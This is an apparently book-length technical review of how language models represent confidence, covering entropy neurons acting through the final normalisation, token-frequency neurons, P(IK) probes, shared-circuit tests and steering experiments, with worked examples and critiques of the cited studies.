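Curves across layers show that confidence changes late, but not which parts of the network change it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced part of the effect to a few neurons in the last layer. These neurons, called entropy neurons, change how spread out the output probabilities are but rarely change which token is most likely. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p ln p, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In the earlier four-option example, with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.67. Halving the logits raises it to 1.17, and four equal probabilities would give 1.39.

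### How an entropy neuron flattens the output

An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by its activation, a single number that depends on the input, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed that some last-layer neurons in GPT-2 had unusually large output weights that produced almost no change in the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. Training penalises large weights, so weights that did nothing should have shrunk. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons must affect the output in some other way.

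They do it through the final normalisation. Before the unembedding matrix W_U reads the residual stream, the network divides the vector by its own size. Let *x* be the final vector without the neuron's contribution. If we leave out some details (the network also centres the vector and applies a learned rescaling), the logits are

z = k · W_U x / ‖x‖

where *k* is a constant. With the neuron's contribution they become

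z′ = k · W_U (x + n w) / ‖x + n w‖

Suppose that the matrix almost ignores *w*, so that W_U w ≈ 0, and that *w* is at right angles to *x*. The top of the fraction then stays the same, and by Pythagoras' theorem the bottom grows to √(‖x‖² + n²‖w‖²). So

z′ ≈ z · ‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + n²‖w‖²)

The factor multiplying z is below 1 and is the same for every token, so all the logits shrink in proportion. The gaps between them narrow, but their order stays the same. For example, if *x* has length 10 and the neuron writes a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, the sum has a length of about √(100 + 300) = 20. This halves the logits, which lowers the probability of A in the four-option example from 0.81 to 0.55.

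Because of the division, the network can't raise its confidence just by making the whole vector longer. The confidence depends on what share of the vector's length lies in directions that the unembedding matrix uses. The neuron can also raise the confidence by shortening the vector. If the residual stream already has a component pointing the opposite way to *w*, the neuron's contribution can cancel some of it.

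This requires directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks to almost nothing. It is surprising that GPT-2 Small has any, because its matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits and so has room to use every direction. Stolfo and colleagues examined the matrix with a singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular input directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one, called its singular value. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The last dozen or so directions form what they call an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

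Training methods may affect how pronounced this space is. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, Pythia 160M, that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so.

### Testing the route through normalisation

To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is highest for confident errors. They did this once with the divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed should remove most of a neuron's effect if the neuron works by lengthening the vector,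 but should make little difference if it acts on the logits directly. In GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons and differed substantially for six entropy neurons.

The team found entropy neurons in seven models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The derivation above describes the latter models less well, because most of the effect in them does not depend on normalisation.

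In Llama 2 7B, the team also measured how often ablating a neuron changed the top token. Compared with the rest of the last layer, the entropy neurons had a large effect on entropy and little effect on the prediction. This makes it less likely that the ablations simply added noise to a single system that produces both confidence and answers. Such noise would also disturb confidence before it disturbed answers, but ablating other neurons in the same layer should then have produced the same pattern.

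Another test is to remove the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced each variable divisor in four sizes of GPT-2 with a constant, briefly retraining the model after each replacement. The vector's length then no longer affects the divisor, so writing into the null space should do nothing, and they confirmed that the entropy neurons had stopped working. The models still predicted text almost as well as the originals. The largest, GPT-2 XL, had an average loss of 2.40 on one collection of text, against 2.37 for the original.

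However, that collection excluded any sequence containing tokens that were missing from the retraining text. When those sequences were included, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose to 130, because the model was extremely overconfident on a very small number of them. Controlling confidence may therefore matter most for unfamiliar input. The experiment removed everything that normalisation does, so it can't show that the entropy neurons in particular would have prevented these failures.

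Joshi and colleagues tested the null space differently, by rebuilding Phi-2's unembedding matrix without the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of its singular values and repeating their layer-by-layer measurements. Accuracy hardly changed. Calibration shifted somewhat, especially in the worst bin, improving in some places and worsening in others. They conclude that the null space plays a supporting role in calibration.

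But this test leaves the entropy neurons' main route intact. The rebuilt matrix acts on the vector after the network has divided it by its length, and that length still includes what the entropy neurons added. If the smallest singular values were exactly zero, deleting them would change nothing, and the entropy neurons would still have their full effect. A direct test would delete the null-space part of the residual stream before the division. The test also removed a broad set of directions, whereas Stolfo and colleagues counted only the bottom 1% as null in most of their models, so some of the changes in calibration may come from directions that have a small effect on the logits.

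Joshi and colleagues also found that their "calibration direction" is spread across the whole range of singular directions instead of being concentrated in the null space. If it does regulate confidence, it probably works differently from the entropy neurons.

### Neurons that follow word frequency

When a model is uncertain about the next token, its predictions can also shift toward how often each token appears in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found this in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count the tokens. The higher the entropy of the model's output distribution, the closer that distribution tended to be to the token frequencies. They then looked for last-layer neurons that move the output toward or away from these frequencies, and called them token-frequency neurons.

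Let *v* be a list with one number for each token, its log frequency minus the average log frequency. A pure token-frequency neuron would change the logits to

z′ = z + a · v

where *a* depends on how active the neuron is and can be positive or negative. This adds a different amount to each token, so it can change their order. Suppose a rare word has a logit of 3, a common word has a logit of 2, and the common word is about twelve times as frequent, which puts their log frequencies 2.5 apart. With *a* at 0.5, the common word gains 1.25 on the rare one and takes the lead. On a multiple-choice question, such a neuron could favour the letter A over D simply because "A" is also a word.

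To measure how much of a neuron's effect comes from changing the logits along *v*, the team ablated the neuron and then restored the logits' original component along *v*. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, this change accounted for about 60% of the effect of some neurons. One neuron in Pythia 410M raises the output's entropy and brings it closer to the overall token frequencies, but unexpectedly does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the true frequencies means making those tokens less likely.

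### What sets the control

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the strongest entropy neurons. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss from the error. In general, it slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging.

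A component that scaled down the logits by the same factor every time would also appear to detect errors. If we halve the logits 4, 2, 1 and 1 for answers A, B, C and D, the loss rises from 0.21 to 0.60 if A is correct, and falls from 3.21 to 2.10 if C is correct. Flattening the distribution always lowers the loss on confident errors and raises it on confident correct answers, whether or not anything in the network can tell them apart.

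To find out what sets the neuron's activation, the team gave the model 100 tokens from a web page, followed by a copy of the same tokens. Language models continue such copies with high confidence because they have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. During the second half of the input, the entropy of the output fell sharply and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the team prevented neuron 2378's activation from rising above its first-half average, entropy fell by up to another 70%, which shows that the neuron had been holding down the model's confidence. The effect was smaller, at up to 20%, in ordinary text containing a repeated string of six tokens.

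Another neuron, 2870, is strongly active only for the first few tokens of a long repetition. Stolfo and colleagues use an example to explain why this would be useful. If "Mr. Smith" appears in a text and a second "Mr." follows, "Smith" is a good guess for the next word, but it could be someone else. Copying becomes safer the longer the match has lasted.

The team then intervened on the induction heads. Forcing the most important one to attend only to the first token of the text, which in effect switches it off, reduced neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Doing the same to other heads in the same layers had little effect. The team also tried replacing the head's output with its average over many repeated texts, which removes information about which token the head is copying but preserves the signal that something is being repeated. The activation then fell only to about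 8. So the neuron seems to respond mostly to the repetition itself, and much less to the particular token the model is about to predict. The induction heads seem to influence most of the entropy neurons indirectly, through other components in later layers.

Entropy neurons also affect confidence when models answer questions. *INTRYGUE* (2026) describes an experiment on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. In three models, replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their average values consistently lowered the entropy of the generated answers. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect.

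Models with the same entropy neurons could still differ in confidence if they activate those neurons differently. This matters for explaining why assistant training changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the entropy neurons of Llama and Mistral models before and after this training. It selected ten in each version, and eight to ten of them were the same neurons, with nearly identical weights. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence, but it compared only their weights. Earlier layers could activate the same neurons more or less strongly after the training, and only a comparison of activations would rule that out.

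### Does the answer really stay the same?

Ablating entropy neurons sometimes changes a model's answer, as Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation*. They gave models false statements followed by a prompt to repeat them, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 continued this with "English", from memory, but with "Japanese" after the team ablated 12 entropy neurons. If the neurons only rescaled the logits, ablating them could never change the answer of a model that always outputs its top-scoring token. They must therefore also affect how the tokens rank, presumably because the unembedding matrix does not ignore their output completely.

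Such changes are rare, though. With its entropy neurons ablated, Phi-1.5 still answered from memory on 99.5% of the prompts where it had done so before, compared with 99.7% when the team ablated random neurons. The clearest shift was on prompts where the model had given neither the remembered nor the stated answer. It switched to copying the stated answer on 2.5% of these, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The largest reported shift towards copying is 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than about 99% of the random ablations. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the figure was 91 to 93%, which is weaker evidence that entropy neurons differ from random ones.

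The same neurons have also turned up in a study that was not about confidence. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, sorted the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP by their function. Balogh describes 20 of them as an "exception handler", and they include four of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues analysed. The five "core" neurons, two of which are entropy neurons, contribute 54% of the length of the exception handler's output. Yet removing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%. (Perplexity is *e* to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.)

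Balogh's explanation is that the core neurons push the output towards common function words such as "the" and "in", and the rest of the residual stream overrides this. For the two entropy neurons, the null space provides a simpler explanation, because writing into it adds a lot of length to the residual stream but has little direct effect on any token. Perplexity also understates what a confidence control does, since it averages over cases where hedging helps and cases where it hurts. This fits Balogh's breakdown, in which removing the core neurons raised perplexity by 2.4% where the next token was hard to predict and lowered it by 0.4% where it was easy.

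The other two entropy neurons, 584 and 2378, belong to a group of ten that Balogh describes as suppressing wrong candidates. Removing that group raised perplexity by 1.3%. Rescaling the logits can't single out particular candidates, so either these two neurons do more than rescale or the suppression comes from the other eight. Repeating the ablation with the divisor held fixed would help determine which explanation is right.

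The last MLP as a whole does change answers. On about 78,000 tokens in the most predictable contexts, it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, while lowering the correct token's average probability by 0.02. So the layer that contains the confidence control also improves the choice of token, and it can make the model more accurate and less confident at the same time.

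It is unclear how well these findings carry over to larger models. Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Tighidet and colleagues tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and models already differ within that range. In GPT-2, the neurons that write into the null space have longer output weights than other neurons, but in Llama-3-8B they have shorter ones, so each adds little length unless it is very active.

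### Steering towards "correct"

A more direct way to look for a separate confidence mechanism is to find an internal signal of correctness and test what it controls. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, did this in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model. Such models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens they are most confident about rather than going from left to right. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer tokens to predict whether the model had correctly solved a school mathematics problem containing typing errors. They then steered the model along the probe's direction on 200 new problems.

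Pushing the activations towards "correct" lowered the log-probability of the answer the model had already given by 0.0016 per unit of steering. Random vectors of the same length raised it by much less. The steering did not detectably change the probability of the right answer, or the model's accuracy when it solved another 100 problems from scratch. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the direction controls confidence and not correctness.

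The effect is statistically clear but very small. Across the full tested range of eight units, the log-probability changed by about 0.013, a relative change of about 1.3% in the probability. A push this weak would rarely change an answer even if confidence and choice came from the same computation, so the steady accuracy is little evidence of whether they are separate. The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because a push towards "correct" made the model less confident in its answer, by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. If the model based its confidence on this correctness signal, the push should have made it more confident.

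In other models, steering with a correctness signal has changed the answers too. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that steering three models along a learned correctness direction improved both accuracy and calibration. The gain in calibration may partly result from the gain in accuracy, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it gets more questions right at the same level of confidence.

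### Could a volume control carry evidence about correctness?

An entropy neuron scales the logits up or down together, like a volume control. The ablations show that it is largely a separate component from those that choose the answer, at least in the models where most of its effect passes through normalisation. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that changes the answer and leaves the confidence alone, and none of these experiments provides one.

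Whether the control involves separate information depends on what sets it. It multiplies all the logits on a question by the same factor, but that factor can differ between questions. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.81 on two questions and is right on only one of them. Halving the logits on both lowers both probabilities to 0.55, so the confidence still doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Halving them only on the question the model got wrong leaves the right answer at 0.81 and lowers the wrong one to 0.55. To treat the two questions differently in this way, the neuron has to receive evidence from earlier in the network about which answer is wrong.

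In the case researchers have traced furthest, the upstream signal indicates that the text is repeating. This is useful for calibration because it shows how reliable copying is in general, but it doesn't evaluate the particular token the model is about to produce. Balogh's results are also compatible with a control that depends on how confident the model already is. Seven other neurons in the same MLP tend to be active together when the context is predictable, and the exception handler is much less active when they are all active. Before the MLP acts, the probability of the top token averages 0.25 when all seven are active and 0.06 when none are. A control that followed this pattern could be responding to the existing answer probability, as a first-order account would predict.

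An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by comparing questions where the model's answer has the same probability before the entropy neurons act. If the neurons were more active on wrong answers than on right ones, their input would contain information about correctness that the answer probability does not.

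## Do the same parts produce the answer and the sense of knowing it?

A probe trained on a model's activations at the end of a question, before the model has written any of the answer, can often predict whether the answer will be right. An entropy neuron would need this kind of evidence. The probe estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", for the question as a whole rather than for any particular answer. The signal might come from the process that retrieves the answer, or the network might assess the question separately.

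### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer to a question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from a model and calculated the fraction that were right. They then gave the model a second output, next to the one that predicts tokens, and trained it to predict this fraction at the last token of the question. In a model with 52 billion parameters, this second output had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions.

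The team retrained the whole network along with the new output, so this was not a probe in the usual sense. The result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the prediction was there before the retraining. P(IK) also measures success, which is not always the same as knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

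Still, the score depended on whether the model had access to the answer. P(IK) was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had not included any such articles.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for the signal in models they had not retrained. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and then averaged the vectors separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *w*, and a new question with vector *h* gets the score

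score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. They computed the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a second predictor on the text of the same trivia questions. It used a general-purpose numerical summary of each question and had no access to the model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

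| Test questions | Direction in the model's activations | Predictor using only the text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

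On trivia, the predictor that used only the text usually did better than the internal direction. But most of what it had learned applied only to trivia, while the internal direction also worked on most of the other datasets.

The exception was GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. The direction worked well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic itself is not the obstacle, although Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning have distinct internal signals of correctness. A model can recall a fact or do a short sum in a single pass through its layers. After reading a word problem, it may still have to work through many of the steps that determine its answer. Cencerrado and colleagues still found some information at that point about whether the answer would be correct. Directions learned on each dataset, GSM8K included, did reasonably well on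 new questions from that dataset. These directions often had little in common, which suggests that some picked up cues specific to one dataset.

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate whether a model can answer a question accurately, without any training. They prompt the model to say only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can. They then apply the final readout at every layer and at the last several token positions, and average the probabilities of "Yes", giving the most weight to the last layer and token. Over two sets of factual questions and GSM8K, the average AUROC was 0.60, 0.64 and 0.67 for models with 3.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the last layer and token alone gave only 0.56, so some of the information in earlier layers does not reach the model's own yes-or-no answer. In the smallest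 model, the averaging made no difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less accurate than methods that examine a finished answer.

### Knowledge or difficulty?

All of these signals could reflect how hard a question is for any model. A probe that gives a low score to questions about obscure rivers would predict a model's mistakes quite well without detecting anything about what that model knows.

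Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same design trained on different text. The models, A and B, mostly succeeded and failed on the same trivia questions, so the useful cases were the 650 that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, each model's score should not depend on which model knew the answer. A's average score was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. Each score therefore reflected something specific to its model, but not much. The team also trained each model to predict the other's success. B was better than A at predicting B's success (an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.85), but the two were equally good at predicting A's.

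In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this idea on a larger scale, with ordinary probes. They trained some probes to predict a model's success on a question from its own activations, and others to predict it from another model's activations. The three main models were similar in size (7 to 9 billion parameters). Across all the questions, the other models' activations were generally about as informative as the model's own.

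But on about 80% of the factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong, so a signal about whether Llama knows the answer usually predicts whether Qwen does too. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions as before, but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions than the other models' activations in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. The advantage was small, at most 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers when the team added a fourth, larger model to the comparison. It was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable starting around layers 10 to 15, where other research finds that models retrieve facts. There was no such advantage in mathematics, and on one set of word problems the other models' activations were often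 more informative.

This test may exaggerate the size of the advantage. On questions where exactly one model is right, any sign in Llama's activations that Llama will succeed is also a sign that Qwen will fail. A probe that treats it as a sign of Qwen's success will do worse than one that uses only the question's difficulty. But this could not happen if the activations contained only information about difficulty, so the result is still good evidence that they contain some model-specific information.

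On factual questions, the probes seem to detect mostly how hard a question is for many models, plus a little about what the particular model can retrieve. Much of that shared difficulty may depend on how familiar the models are with the things a question mentions. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy. Even what the probes detect about the particular model may not indicate whether its answer is correct. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and others, which found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves the wrong fact as when it retrieves the right one. A probe could then detect that the model had retrieved a fact, but not that the fact was wrong.

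### Which parts do the answer and P(IK) depend on?

If P(IK) reflects retrieval, disrupting retrieval should disrupt both the answer and the prediction of success. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu et al., 2025) tested this in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Its "shared circuits hypothesis" is that the components that answer the question also provide information about uncertainty. The alternative is that separate components either refine a rough signal from the answering process or calculate uncertainty on their own.

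The researchers used five sets of questions, nearly all of which test factual recall. They sampled 32 answers from the model for each training question and trained linear probes to predict the fraction that were correct, using the last layer's output at the last token of the prompt. They then intervened on the model in three ways and compared the effects on its answers and on the probes' predictions.

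The first was causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", they replaced the initial vectors for the name with zeros, so the model could not tell whom the question was about. Then they restored the original activations at one location at a time. At each, they recorded *m*, the probability of the right answer's first token, and *p*, the probe's output. The hypothesis predicts that both recover by the same proportion:

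(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For example, suppose removing the name lowers *m* from 0.8 to 0.2 and *p* from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one vector raises *p* halfway, to 0.6, then *m* should also rise halfway, to 0.5.

The prediction was fairly accurate, with an R² above 0.6 in most cases. (An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.) To check that this was not a coincidence, Teplica and colleagues shuffled the locations many times and recomputed the fit. The real fit was better than chance for 403 of the 414 combinations of model and question. The locations that mattered most were in the earlier layers at the subject's name and in the later layers at the last token.

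In the second experiment, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by setting its output to zero. They predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the average probe output changed. The predictions beat chance in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations, but the match was much looser, with a median R² of 0.33. In a few cases R² was well below zero, as low as −0.81 for Llama 2 13B Chat on one dataset.

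Because other layers can make up for a missing one, the third experiment removed about a fifth of the layers' attention and MLP outputs at once, chosen at random. From thousands of such trials, the team estimated how much each of these outputs contributes to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were correlated beyond chance in all but one case, but one set explained only 6% to 53% of the variation in the other.

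Teplica and colleagues conclude that answering a question and judging confidence in the answer rely on largely, but not entirely, the same parts of the network. They suggest that a model's representation of its confidence comes mainly from its own process of answering.

### Why the match is weaker evidence than it looks

The probe takes as input the vector that the model is about to turn into its first answer token, so any damage that changes this vector changes both the probe's input and the answer. Even if a model had a separate group of components that used the retrieved fact to judge whether it knows the answer, disrupting retrieval would damage both the answer and the judgment. Finding that group would require an intervention that changes the probe's output but not the answer. The overall correlation could be high even if damaging a few components had this effect.

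Zeroing a layer can also break a model in general. Teplica and colleagues note that removing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to produce coherent language. A few such layers are enough to pass the shuffling test. For example, a model might have an accuracy of 0.6 and be almost unaffected by ablating any of 30 layers, while ablating either of two others reduces both its accuracy and the probe's output to zero. The effects on accuracy and the probe would match closely, and shuffling the layers would nearly always destroy that match. But this would show only that the model needs those two layers to work at all. Causal tracing is less open to this objection because it restores information about one subject instead of removing a whole layer.

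The second experiment also ignored the direction of changes in the probe's output, because severe damage can make the output go up. So if accuracy dropped by 0.3 and the probe's confidence rose by 0.3, the prediction counted as perfect. This is reasonable for a claim about where the computations happen, since both quantities depended on the layer. But a confidence signal that rises as the answers get worse is not tracking knowledge. A stricter prediction, that the probe's output would equal the damaged model's accuracy, beat chance in 27 of the 38 cases.

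"The same parts" here also means the same layers, or the same attention and MLP blocks within them. An experiment that removes a whole MLP block, for example, cannot separate the effects of its entropy neurons from those of other neurons in the block that help choose the answer.

One exception involved a question about who owns Google Street View. Restoring the word "Google" to the question made the probe more confident, but made the right answer, also "Google", less likely than when the word was removed. This pattern was common when the answer appeared in the question. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may have a mechanism that stops it from copying words out of the question. If so, that mechanism affects the answer but not the probe. They also found that the answer and the uncertainty information often reach the last position through different attention layers, although they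 regard these differences as small.

The tracing experiment excluded questions where the model gave the first token of the right answer a probability of 0.05 or less, because there was nothing to restore. This removed most confident mistakes, where a separate check on the answer would matter most. In one confident mistake, about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, the probe seemed to follow the path of the model's wrong answer. The shared-circuits hypothesis would predict this, but it is only one example.

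*SCIURus* makes it likely that P(IK) depends on retrieving the answer, much as silencing a motion-sensitive brain area changed both monkeys' choices and their confidence. The study does not rule out other components that affect only confidence, and it did not measure stated confidence. P(IK) cannot include any evaluation of the finished answer, so *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses it as a control when testing whether the position after the answer carries additional information.

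### Can the answer's own logits be enough?

A model would not need to assess its answer separately if the signal that selects the answer also showed how reliable it was. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using the difference between the logits of two possible answers, LD = ℓ_A − ℓ_B. The sign of LD determines the choice, and its size determines the probability of the chosen answer, which is 1/(1 + e^(−|LD|)) considering only these two options. If LD also shows reliability, its size should behave like the strength of the evidence on each trial.

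The test is whether confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors as the evidence gets stronger, a pattern familiar from research on animals and people. Suppose the decision depends on *d* = Δ + ε, where Δ is the strength of the evidence for the right answer and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence depends on |*d*|. If Δ rises from 0.5 to 2, the average |*d*| rises from 1.0 to 2.1 for correct choices and falls from 0.64 to 0.37 for errors. It falls for errors because noise that outweighs strong evidence usually does so only slightly.

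The same image always produces the same logits, so these models have no such noise. Kumaran and colleagues replaced it by varying irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the shapes, while holding the difficulty fixed. They tested four models that accept images, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemini Flash 3, on judgements of contrast, size and shape. Among equally difficult images, the models were more likely to be right when |LD| was larger. The rising and falling pattern also appeared in every combination of model and task but one, where |LD| on errors stayed flat.

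Comparisons of city populations are closer to the factual questions used for P(IK). Qwen got only 62% of these right, and the true ratio of the populations poorly predicted its individual choices. Yet among pairs with similar ratios, |LD| still predicted which choices were correct. The logits thus carried information about what the model had recalled on that question, beyond how difficult the question was.

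This evidence favours a first-order account, at least in the sense that simple choices provide a useful confidence signal without further evaluation. It is weaker evidence of how the network works. Kumaran and colleagues describe their conclusion as about function, not implementation, and leave open that models may add a second evaluation, especially when stating their confidence. Fleming and Daw's second-order model can also produce the same rising and falling pattern. On harder questions about scenes of several objects, |LD| still helped to predict correctness after Kumaran's team accounted for how blurred the image was. But |LD| on errors was flat or rose as the images became clearer. The team could not tell whether the first-order account fails there, because nobody knows how blur translates into evidence for either answer.

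They also checked whether a model acts on this signal. After each contrast judgement, the model was told to keep its answer if it was at least 60% likely to be right and otherwise to withhold it. It withheld 88% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were correct, compared with 92% of all its answers. |LD| predicted whether it withheld an answer better than the difficulty of the image did (AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80).

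This shows good ranking but very poor calibration, since 91% of the withheld answers were right and the instructions called for keeping nearly all of them. The model's decisions agreed with a cut-off on |LD| in 92% of cases, which Kumaran and colleagues take as a close match. However, if the cut-off withholds as many answers as the model did, the two would agree about 78% of the time by chance. The decisions to withhold therefore largely followed the answer's logits, though other factors could also have influenced them.

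### Is assessing a problem separate from solving it?

*Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion using problems that require reasoning. It describes a model as having two systems, one that assesses a problem and one that carries out the solution.

They first trained probes to predict, from the last token of a problem, whether the model would solve it. To keep the probes from using superficial cues, they narrowed 3,000 math problems to 423 that the model solved and 423 that it didn't, with the same mix of topics and similar lengths. The probes were right 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose as the model read more of the problem, from 54% a tenth of the way through to 74% at the end.

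The team then steered the model along the probe's direction on problems that the probe predicted it would fail. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the probe's average prediction of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model still solved 8.4% of them. Results were similar for logic puzzles, programming and planning. Steering in the opposite direction on problems the model could solve did not change its performance either.

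The jump in the probe's prediction is weak evidence that the model's assessment changed. The probe computes *h* · *w* and converts it to a probability, and the team steered by adding a multiple of the same *w*. Adding α*w* raises *h* · *w* by α‖w‖² no matter what *w* represents, so a large enough α always pushes the probability close to 1. If the model had also become more willing to attempt problems, or had stated a higher confidence, that would show it uses this direction as an assessment. Without such a change, the steering may have altered something that only the probe uses.

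Even if the assessment did change, unchanged accuracy would not show that the assessment was computed separately from the answer. On a first-order account, too, the confidence readout can change without changing the process that finds the answer, and there is no obvious reason why a stronger expectation of success would help a model do algebra. Both results can be true, because the experiment tests whether assessment controls solving, while *SCIURus* tested whether assessment and solving depend on the same earlier parts.

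Sanyal and colleagues explain the separation by geometry. They measured how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where each λ_i is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. The ratio was 34 to 44 at the end of the problems and 16 to 18 while the model was writing solutions. They argue that a nudge in the larger space is too small to redirect the process in the smaller one. But the two measurements also come from different kinds of text. The ends of many unrelated problems may simply vary more than the steps of worked solutions, which share much of their vocabulary and form. A process that uses few dimensions can also still depend on an earlier one that uses many.

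### Recognising a name

Research on how models handle names provides better causal evidence for a distinct signal of knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, to look for features active on only one of the two groups.

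Some features worked for all four types of name. One was active on invented names, such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", and another was active on real names. In the smaller Gemma model, which has 26 layers, features from about layer 9 onwards best separated the two groups. The features activate at the last token of the name, which can come before the model has read what the question asks about it.

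Steering with these features changed the model's behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and refused a question about a well-known player. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction, the model refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to make up facts about a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, far outside the normal range, but the researchers used random features at the same strength as a control. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

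The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Later attention heads normally collect facts about the subject from the position of its name and move them to the end of the question. When the feature is strong, these heads attend less to the name. So one early signal influences both whether the model answers and what it can retrieve. This may help explain why restoring activations at the subject's name had such similar effects on the answer and the probe in *SCIURus*. The signal is distinct from the answer, but it arises before the answer, so it cannot be an evaluation of it.

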